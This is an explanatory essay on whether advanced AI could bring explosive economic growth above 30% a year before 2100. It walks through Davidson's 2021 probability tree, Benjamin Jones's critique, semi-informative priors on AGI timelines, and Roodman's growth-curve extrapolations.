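# Could sufficiently advanced AI arrive in time for explosive economic growth this century?

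## Explosive growth and why it would need AI

Gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines explosive growth as growth above 30% a year, ten times that rate. No large economy has come near this threshold. Even China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than about 10%.

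Most economists and forecasters who think explosive growth is possible before 2100 think it would require AI that can do most human work, in both research and production. Their forecasts therefore depend on when such AI will exist and how it would affect the economy.

### What 30% a year would look like

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At that pace, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in about 2.6 years and grow almost fourteenfold in a decade. The same fourteenfold increase would take nearly 90 years at 3%.

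Davidson's plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates this with familiar changes. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, they would have needed seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken four years. Both examples include diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. GWP rises when people make, buy and use things, so a burst of inventions that stayed in the laboratory would barely raise it.

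Researchers define the threshold slightly differently. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters. If a war halved world output and rebuilding then recovered half the loss in a year, output would grow by 50% that year but remain below its prewar level. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, a slightly lower threshold.

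Growth on this scale may not be good for people. GWP measures the total value of output, not who receives it. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth rises to 15% a year, half the explosive rate, while AI displaces workers, who then have to look for other jobs. Fast growth might also lead to economic collapse. When Roodman (2020) added natural resources to a simulated economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the take-off used them up faster than sunlight renewed them, and output soared and then collapsed.

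### Two records of growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, returning to its earlier trend after depressions and wars. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that this long-run rate did not change with the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as its user could have had in the 1970s, but the user's productivity has risen far less. Perhaps growth would have fallen without these technologies. The obvious forecast from this record is that growth will continue at about the same rate until 2100, with world growth a little higher because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up.

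Over a much longer period, by contrast, the percentage growth rate of world output has itself risen. Economists call this pattern super-exponential, since exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate every year. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each living on a subsistence income of $400 a year. Ten thousand years ago, output took around 3,000 years to double. By 2019 it had reached $74 trillion, twice the figure for 2000. Davidson estimates that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extrapolating that pattern gives 30% annual growth within decades.

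The early figures are poor, however. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one influential set of estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off jump explains the data at least as well as a long, steady acceleration. Roodman replied, in the online discussion of the paper, that growth may well accelerate in episodes and that the episodes may all be over, but that past jumps are hardly evidence against another. That seems right. Growth was once far slower than it is now and has risen by a large factor at least once, so 150 years of steady growth do not settle what happens in the next 75. Saying more requires explaining why growth rose and why it stopped rising.

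### The ideas feedback loop

Some prominent growth economists explain the long acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Suppose, as Davidson does, that every hundred new ideas, such as a better way of farming or a custom that prevents illness, allow the population to double. A small population takes 3,000 years to think of the first hundred. The doubled population takes perhaps 1,000 years to think of the next hundred, and its descendants, doubled again, take perhaps 300.

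Ideas have this power because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Two farmers can use the same ploughing method at the same time, but not the same ox. If a country doubles its farms and farmers, its output doubles, and if it also doubles what each farm gets from the same land and labour, its output quadruples.

Roodman gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double each of the four. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so each stock rises by four units, from two to six, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at one unit,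 output would only have doubled each generation.

This depends on inputs being "accumulable", meaning that more output leads to more of them. Machines always are, since people can use part of what they produce to build more machines. Labour was too as long as food was scarce, because a bigger harvest kept more children alive. Technology followed from labour, because more people had more ideas. There is some evidence for this beyond the shaky world totals. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions long isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions is a small sample, but the chance of a perfect match by luck alone is only 1 in 120.

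Around 1880 the loop broke. Families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. More output now led to richer and better-educated people instead of more people, so labour was no longer accumulable, and growth of income per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards. (World growth went on rising until about 1960, because poorer countries were catching up.)

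The timing fits the theory well but does not prove it. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single change in the economy's structure around the Industrial Revolution, such as a shift to kinds of production that need little land. If they are right, there is less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again.

### Machines that do the work of people

Building more ordinary machines cannot restore the loop, because each new machine adds less than the one before while the number of workers stays fixed. Davidson imagines making a billion excellent laptops and giving them to the workers who would gain the most from them. Output rises, but the next billion laptops help less, and after ten billion, another billion make almost no difference because nobody is free to use them.

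How quickly the gains run out depends on how well machines can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, a shortage of workers holds back the economy however many machines there are, but if it is above 1, enough machines can make up for a missing worker entirely. An ordinary laptop needs a user. If each laptop came with an AI that could do any work a person could do on it, every new laptop would also add a worker, and a shortage of people would no longer hold back the economy.

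Labour could then accumulate again, because people could turn output into more AI workers. More ideas would raise output, some of which would go into more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This loop could also run much faster than the old one, since world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and factories can increase the stock of computers by far more than that. Using an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and the hardware prices of the time, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a machine that does the work of one person would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested about a fifth of its output, in line with past saving rates in Western countries, would grow by more than 30% a year even if its technology never improved. The calculation rests on two enormous assumptions, that software is as efficient as the brain and that AI is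 as productive as the average American worker.

It is hard to think of anything besides AI that would turn extra output into extra labour fast enough for explosive growth. Higher birth rates would let the workforce grow with output again, but a child takes about twenty years to become a worker. Cheap energy would raise output but not the number of workers. Roodman also names AI as the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

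But research gets harder over time, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Chip makers, for example, have had to spend more and more to keep improving their chips. Over the past 80 years or so, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person has grown only at a constant rate. Davidson gives about 75% credence to theories in which growth has stayed steady because the rising number of researchers has offset the diminishing returns to their work. If those theories are right, growth should slow this century as population growth slows, unless machines also do research.

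If AI systems join the research workforce, research effort can rise with output instead of with population. Growth can then accelerate if effort rises faster than research gets harder. In the models Davidson reviewed, it does so at realistic rates of diminishing returns, provided that AI can replace human workers, but a much steeper rise in difficulty would reverse the result. Davidson thought it unlikely that harder research, rather than smaller families, had ended the earlier acceleration in growth. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output. There is also a narrower feedback loop within AI research, where AI systems help build better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports signs of this loop over the past year, but in some of the cases it models, a continuing need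 for people, computing power or data breaks the loop.

The other obstacle is work that machines cannot do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument, uses the example of software, which accounts for about 2% of spending in the US economy. If AI made all software free, output would rise, but people would still need land, energy and physical goods, which would not be free. An essential task that stays slow or costly is a weak link that limits the output of everything that depends on it. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. This would also explain why a century and a half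 of automation did not change the 2% growth trend, since people remained indispensable somewhere in nearly every process.

### The three questions behind every forecast

A forecast of explosive growth from AI has to answer three questions, and most forecasts answer only one or two of them.

According to Davidson, AI would suffice for explosive growth if it greatly sped up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the use of new technology. "Sufficiently advanced AI" is shorthand for AI that does this. A system that wrote flawless software and proved hard theorems would fall short if factories, laboratories and building sites went on as before. Other forecasters ask about different kinds of AI, such as AI that can do every job as well as a person or AI that can do any task a person could do remotely, so a date forecast for one kind does not apply to another.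 Cotra's transformative AI is a special case, because its definition already includes the growth.

To bring about explosive growth this century, sufficiently advanced AI would have to arrive some way before 2100. Firms would need time to build the computers and robots and to reorganise their work around them, and growth would need time to climb from 3% to 30%. AI that arrived in 2095 might well be too late.

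Even if sufficiently advanced AI arrived in time, explosive growth might not follow. Governments might restrict the AI, mining and slow experiments might limit growth, or people might choose to grow more slowly. The conditional probability of explosive growth is the chance that it happens given that the AI has arrived in time. Multiplying this by the chance that the AI does arrive in time gives the overall chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century, which Davidson put at 10% or more in 2021.

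## The 2021 estimate that tied growth to AI's arrival date

The figure of 10% or more was a lower bound. In Appendix G of the 2021 report, Davidson gives a best guess of about 30%. He reached it with a probability tree, a diagram that splits the question into smaller ones and gives each a probability.

Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson's aim was to find out, for Open Philanthropy, whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss such a high figure. He concluded that it did not, but he calls his own probabilities "not at all robust".

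### How capable the AI must be

Davidson starts from an imaginary robot that can replace any human worker at lower cost, because such a robot is easy to put into a growth model. He then asks how much less capable AI could be and still cause explosive growth. In some models, growth stays steady until a large enough share of income goes to machines, then accelerates. In others, growth accelerates only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers rises above 1.

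Davidson gives most weight to models that divide the economy into many tasks, all of them essential. In these models, automating a fixed batch of tasks raises growth only temporarily. To keep growth permanently higher, firms have to automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If that fraction is a half, machines do 50% of all tasks after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. To keep growth accelerating, the fraction itself has to rise, so that machines do perhaps 50%, then 80%, then 95%. This is why Davidson's threshold concerns the speed and breadth of automation in production, research and the use of new technology. The models exaggerate growth by assuming that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks, but understate it by assuming that firms cannot redesign their work to avoid a task that machines cannot do.

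A threshold like that is hard to date, so Davidson uses a stand-in, the virtual worker, which he calls an "extremely rough-and-ready" answer. A virtual worker is AI, in one system or several, that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. It cannot do physical work, but Davidson believes it would probably lead quickly to robots good enough for explosive growth. He does not give his reasons in the report, and the tree has no separate step for the robots. If a virtual worker had only an 80% chance of leading to such robots in time, the probability of AI-driven explosive growth would fall by a fifth.

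Davidson allows that something less than a virtual worker might be enough, such as AI that did most remote work and left the rest to people. But his stated doubts are mostly about whether even a virtual worker would be enough. In a footnote, he says he is not confident that AI with human-level scientific skill but no body would suffice, and thinks human-level robotics would also be necessary. In his plain-language summary, AI has to be able to replace people in most jobs, including starting businesses and running and upgrading factories.

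### Why 2080

In the tree, explosive growth means that world output per person grows by over 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. Output per person is a slightly stricter measure than GWP while population is still rising. In the models that Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even after AI robots existed. Even if each robot could perfectly replace a worker, the economy would still have to build enough of them to matter beside billions of people. He therefore set the deadline for a virtual worker at 2080, which left twenty years for growth to speed up. He had not looked into the question in depth but thought the date cautious, and he expected a virtual worker to bring explosive growth within years.

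The lag depends on how quickly the growth rate can double. Going from 3% to 30% takes 3.3 doublings. If each doubling takes five years, the increase takes 17 years, so the AI has to arrive by about 2083 for growth to reach 30% by 2100. If each takes ten years, the increase takes 33 years and the AI has to arrive by about 2067. Davidson's date implies a doubling every six years.

The doublings of the growth rate need not take equal time. In the curve that Roodman fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, the growth rate rises by about 46% on average whenever output doubles. An economy that started at 3% growth and followed this curve would need about 30 years to double its growth rate, 15 to double it again and 8 for the next doubling. The full increase would take about 55 years, so AI would have to arrive by 2045. If the AI feedback loop were only as strong as the old human one, Davidson's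 date of 2080 would therefore be far too late. His date is cautious only if the new loop is much stronger, as it may well be.

If the loop is that strong, the exact deadline matters less than the choice of forecast. Moving the deadline from 2080 to 2100 raises Cotra's best guess from about 70% to 80%, and Davidson's earlier forecast, based on historical analogies, from 15% to about 20%. The two forecasts are about 55 points apart for 2080.

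### The chance of arrival by 2080

Davidson drew on three kinds of evidence from outside the report: Cotra's forecast of when enough computing power will be affordable, a survey of AI researchers, and his own forecast from historical analogies. He meant that last forecast as a starting point before looking at AI itself.

| Evidence | Figures for 2080 | Figure used | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
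| Computing power (Cotra) | 40% low, 70% best guess, 90% high | 50% | 0.70 | 35 points |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 30% or 60%, depending on the question | 45% | 0.15 | 6.75 points |
| Historical analogies | 4% low, 15% best guess, 30% high | 15% | 0.15 | 2.25 points |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 44%, rounded to 45% |

The survey figure is the midpoint Davidson took between the results of two questions that describe nearly the same thing. Researchers who were asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave about a 60% chance by 2080. Others were asked about machines that could take over every occupation, and their answers imply only about 30%. Both questions include physical work, so they cover more than a virtual worker could do, while the historical forecast concerns AI that can do almost any cognitive task. The weighted average therefore mixes dates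 for somewhat different machines.

The computing forecast accounts for 35 of the 44 percentage points, so anyone who distrusts it has little reason to accept the 45% estimate. Davidson lowered Cotra's best guess from 70% to 50%, mostly because he gave less weight to the scenarios in which training needs the least computation, and partly because explosive growth might need more capable AI than Cotra had in mind. Using Cotra's 70% would raise the chance of arrival to 58%, while giving all three kinds of evidence equal weight instead would lower it to 37%.

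### The chance of growth once the AI exists

Davidson estimates the conditional probability of explosive growth by first asking whether AI robots would tend to cause it, setting aside unexpected obstacles. He puts about 80% weight on theories in which new ideas are the main source of growth. With realistic numbers, those theories imply that AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth. He raises the figure to 90% because many rival theories have the same implication, then lowers it back to 80% because no economist has been able to test any of these models on an economy where machines can entirely replace people. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that none of the theories fits such an economy.

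Davidson then puts a 25% chance on some obstacle that the models leave out, such as regulation or the time people need to adjust. He counters that the rewards for removing an obstacle would be huge, and that one country willing to remove it would be enough. He adds that people already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year, and that bacterial populations grow far faster. The comparison with businesses is weak because a fast-growing company can hire workers and buy supplies from a much larger economy around it, which the world as a whole cannot do. Davidson says he did very little research on this step.

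Multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives 60%. Davidson adds that he would have said about 75% if he had estimated the number directly instead of splitting it up. The 15-point gap between his two answers gives some idea of how uncertain the estimate is.

Davidson multiplies a 45% chance that the AI arrives in time by a 60% chance that explosive growth follows, which gives 27%. He also allows a 2% chance of explosive growth if the AI does not arrive in time, for instance because people learn to run copies of human brains on computers. This adds about one point, and he rounds the total to 30%. He considers slowing growth the most likely outcome, at about 40%, and gives about 25% to growth near its recent rate and about 8% to a long period of growth between 5% and 30%. These figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them.

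### Why the headline says "over 10%"

At the front of the report, Davidson gives a chance of more than 30% that the AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows, which multiply to more than 10%. Both probabilities are minimums, well below the 45% and 60% in the appendix. A minimum was enough to answer Open Philanthropy's question, since even a 10% chance means that nobody can confidently rule out explosive growth. But the appendix figures multiply to 27%, so a reader who sees only the headline will think Davidson considered explosive growth about a third as likely as he did.

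Davidson also writes that on a different day his estimate might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. This range describes how much his judgement might vary, and he did not calculate it from data. Fairly ordinary changes to the probabilities in the tree are enough to produce the whole range. A 25% chance of arrival would give 15% if the rest of the tree stayed the same. An 80% chance of arrival, together with the 75% he would have picked directly for the second step, would give 60%.

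### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review the report. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, praises its balance but considers 30% growth "very unlikely", without naming a probability. (He is not the Jones who makes the argument about weak links, though the two have written together on AI and growth.)

Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it might do so again. Benjamin Jones objects that the ratio depends entirely on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History reliably shows that growth can increase by about three percentage points, and explosive growth needs another 27. Davidson answers that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong.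 That is a good reason not to dismiss 30% out of hand, but it doesn't make the ratio more reliable, and Davidson concedes that he now relies on it less.

Davidson and Benjamin Jones came closer to agreeing on how long the growth would have to last. Twenty-five years at 30% would make people about 700 times richer (Jones rounds this to 1,000), whereas average income in the United States today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive. One generation would see several times all the material progress in history. Davidson replies that much early progress went into feeding more people rather than making them richer, and that ten years of explosive growth would be more like repeating the past century. Jones accepts part of this and says that a limited period, such as a decade, seems more plausible, which is only a little less than Davidson's tree requires.

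The main disagreement is about bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent because its products became cheap. In Benjamin Jones's view, the economy comes to consist of whatever people want and are still bad at producing. Self-driving cars would save the driver's labour but would not get anyone across town faster, and adding more might worsen traffic. Large gains would need a new way to travel, and finding one might take slow experiments that thinking could not replace.

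Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson says that output would quadruple. The gap comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). In a standard formula with equally important tasks, output is multiplied by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Davidson uses two-thirds for σ, which gives 4. Benjamin Jones's 50% requires a σ of about 0.37.

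Neither gain would be enough for the tree. At 30% growth a year, an economy would use up a fourfold gain in just over five years and a 50% gain in about a year and a half. Ten years of such growth would require an almost fourteenfold gain. To produce that gain under the same formula, with nothing else changing, AI would have to make about 73% of tasks infinitely productive if Davidson's elasticity is right, or about 99% if the lower one is. Davidson answers that AI workers would move on to new things that people value, such as much longer lives, or would design robots for building work. That may be right, but it requires AI to keep taking over new kinds of tasks, including physical ones, which is much more than doing existing office work very well.

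Davidson also looked for growth that would need little new infrastructure. World income averages about $10,000 a person, and some people spend over $1 million a year. If AI let everyone live like them within 18 years, income would grow by about 30% a year without any new kinds of product. Benjamin Jones replies that poor countries already fail to use existing technologies, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that nobody has explained how AI would fix these problems. Davidson points to skilled migrants, who typically earn high salaries even in poor countries, as a sign that a shortage of skill is part of the problem. His millionaire example also seems to overlook how much of a millionaire's spending goes on houses, land and other people's time.

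Benjamin Jones expects the people who would lose out from automation to resist it, including pilots, doctors and government employees with strong unions. Davidson agrees that this could cause long delays but not that it could stop growth for good, because if just one region let AI automate its economy, others would copy it or end up with much smaller economies by comparison. But a delay could still prevent explosive growth by 2100. If a virtual worker arrived in 2080 and resistance held it back for twenty years, no time would be left for growth to build up before the forecast ended.

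Nearly all of these objections concern the 25% chance Davidson gave to unexpected obstacles, the number he had studied least. If that chance were 50%, the probability of AI-driven explosive growth would fall from 27% to 18%. At 75%, it would be 9%, just below the headline minimum. So someone could accept Davidson's arrival date and growth theory and still reject his conclusion.

### What Davidson has said since

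By 2023 Davidson had become more confident both that advanced AI would arrive in time and that it would cause explosive growth. In the 80,000 Hours interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*, he says that AI capable of taking control of society from people is "pretty likely" within 20 years, and that he thinks its arrival by 2070 is more probable than he did a year earlier. He also calls growth at ten times today's rate "a default" once AI can do the work of human researchers. Tens of millions of people now work on new technology, and he expects billions of AI researchers to join them soon after that point, in a workforce that might double every year. If the need for experiments slowed the AI researchers down, they would plan each experiment in far more detail and keep the laboratories running all night.

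These remarks can't be used directly in the tree, because AI that could seize control is not the same as a virtual worker, and "a default" is not a probability. But both would raise the 2021 total.

Tom Davidson's profile page at Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, lists his articles up to October 2026. Several are about AI that speeds up AI research. Others cover an "industrial explosion" and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, a possibility he had raised with Benjamin Jones. No title mentions a new overall probability of explosive growth, so the 30% from 2021 appears to be the last he worked out in full.

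## Forecasts from the history of technology and growth

One of the three forecasts in Davidson's tree, with a weight of 15%, uses no information about how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learns only how much effort researchers are putting in and whether they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is close to a virtual worker. The forecast is the probability that this person should assign to AGI being built by a given year.

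Other forecasters leave AI out and extrapolate from past growth in world output. Both methods are examples of what psychologists call an outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases instead of by its own details.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one sunrise and one failure before the first day. Using the share of past days with a sunrise would instead give 100%, which is far too confident after three days.

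Davidson first applies the rule to AI unchanged, treating each year of research as a trial. By 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of failing for another 16 years was about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The same calculation gives a 48% chance by 2080.

These figures are much too high. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which would have been unreasonable to believe in 1956. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

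### Setting the first-year chance

Davidson keeps Laplace's reasoning but chooses a more realistic starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. A first-year chance of 1/N implies an even chance of success within N − 1 years, so someone who chooses 1 in 300 considers AGI about as likely to arrive before 2255 as after it. A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the chance, but it makes little difference within the range Davidson finds reasonable.

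To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of other projects. He thought the most informative group was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

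The other groups mostly give upper limits. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, and counting two in history gives a limit of 1 in 130. In 2020, researchers were pursuing perhaps ten potentially transformative technologies. If each had a first-year chance above 1 in 100, we would expect more breakthroughs in the next decade than Davidson thought believable. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

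Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and says reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### A worked example

Suppose the first-year chance of success was 1 in 300 and counting starts in 1956. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2080 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 422/423. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 363/423, or about 86%, so the chance of success by 2080 is about 14%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 would give 27%, and 1 in 1,000 would give 5%.

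In this example, 64 years without AGI lower its yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The record of failure therefore gives only weak support to the common argument that nobody should expect human-level machines soon because AI researchers have promised them for decades and never delivered. In this framework, the failures alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5%; anyone who puts it that low must also have expected, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

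After six more years without AGI, at the end of 2026, the yearly chance of developing it is 1 in 370, and the chance of AGI by 2080 is about 13%. Almost all of the drop comes from having 54 years left instead of 60. The calculation depends only on whether AGI exists, so the answer would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020 or had learned to do nine-tenths of all office work.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI, to get a starting point that other evidence could adjust. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were far from AGI. After six years of rapid progress, the omission more likely makes them too low.

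### Counting researchers and computing power

In this example, a year in the 1970s, when the field was small, counts as much as a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

One definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because ideas get harder to find, so a thousand extra years of work achieve less in an old field than in a new one. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and about 11% for AI, judging by the number of published papers. Trials were therefore happening unusually fast in AI, which raises his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

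The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. This requires a conversion rate between research and computation. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

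He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and spending on the largest system to rise from about $4.6 million, the cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, to between $100 million and $100 billion. Together, these changes would increase the computation used for the largest system between 2,000-fold and 2-million-fold. He calculated about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, and raised it to 15% after including estimates of the computation done by the human brain and by evolution. Most of that increase came from counting failures to build AGI from a later date, on the view that failures on very weak computers prove little.

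Davidson then combined the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight on starting in 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
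| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance by 2080 | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He chose the weights by intuition. The central figure for 2080 is almost the same as the 14% in the worked example, but the figure for 2036 is twice what calendar years alone would give.

Counting computation makes the method sensitive to investment in AI but not to what the investment produces. Every 1% increase in computation that does not lead to AGI counts as another failed trial. If a company trained a far larger system that was far more capable but still not AGI, the method would add many failed trials.

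One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, called it useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. This is a fair description of research. AGI probably takes many steps, so the chance of success in 1957 was close to zero and must have risen later. Davidson tested a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. When he gave it the same chance of success within 100 years as the simple model, the yearly chances in the two models were within a factor of two of each other after about 50 years. But this holds only for someone who has no idea how many steps remain, and any knowledge of that is better evidence than the method uses.

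### Extending the curve of world output

Roodman's forecast skips the arrival of AI and gives dates for the growth itself. In the technical paper behind his simulations, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the equation

growth rate = s × (GWP)^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth stays at the same percentage for ever. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Using figures since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

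Roodman's model adds random shocks at every moment, each of which affects all later growth. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, along with everything that followed from it. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures instead of a single forecast. According to Davidson, its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with a 10% chance by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2065. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Nobody should be that sure of anything about the economy, and the figure holds only if the equation is right and stays right.

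An earlier forecast of this kind has just failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of curve to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked eight years after they published. On their curve, population grows faster as it gets larger, and this stopped happening when families became smaller.

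Roodman's curve also fits the present poorly. Models like his typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year. Davidson's growth multiplier model starts instead from the actual rate, about 3.5% over the twenty years before he wrote. As the economy expands, the model multiplies the growth rate by factors drawn from past changes in growth. Those changes include slowdowns, so growth does not always become explosive. The model's median date for explosive growth is 2093, and it gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens.

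The different starting rates account for about half of the 50-year gap between the two medians. Under Roodman's equation, without the shocks, growth would take about 20 years to reach 30% from 7%, but about 46 years from 3.5%. The rest probably comes from recent decades, when output grew a great deal but the growth rate did not rise. Those decades matter more in Davidson's model than in Roodman's, which is fitted to twelve thousand years of data.

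The evidence on the starting rate favours Davidson. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, less than half the rate Roodman's curve implies. Restarting the same curve from 3.1% would move explosive growth to about 2079.

### Why the curve needs AI

Both models extend a pattern from the centuries when more output supported a larger population, a link that broke around 1880, and neither includes AI. Davidson therefore argues against trusting such models unless AI can replace human workers. If such AI arrived in 2060, the acceleration could not begin before then, even though Roodman's median is 2043. The models are better evidence about how growth might behave after such AI arrives, since they give no independent evidence about when that will be.

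Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, but he does not expect infinite output.

Roodman's main argument for taking the curve seriously is that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. If people can increase every input by reinvesting output, economic models almost never produce a constant growth rate unless the modeller assumes one. The usual explanation for steady growth is a steadily growing population, which supplies more and more researchers. But population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at much the same rate. Roodman concludes that the steady growth of the past two centuries may be temporary. This is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 2% a year, but it could just as well slow down as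 speed up.

### The dispute over ancient data

A curve that starts in 10,000 BCE also depends on figures that nobody recorded at the time. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of research notes, shows that Kremer's population series and Angus Maddison's economic series both draw on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison relied on it heavily for every year before 1500. Because the two series share this source, their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

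*Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (Book and Sword, 2015) argues that the evidence is too thin for any history of world population before 1900. Serious estimates for the Roman Empire under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though they start from surviving census figures. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. McEvedy and Jones also tended to assume that population grows exponentially, and picked their numbers to match. That assumption would hide an acceleration rather than create one, but the numbers still cannot show how population grew.

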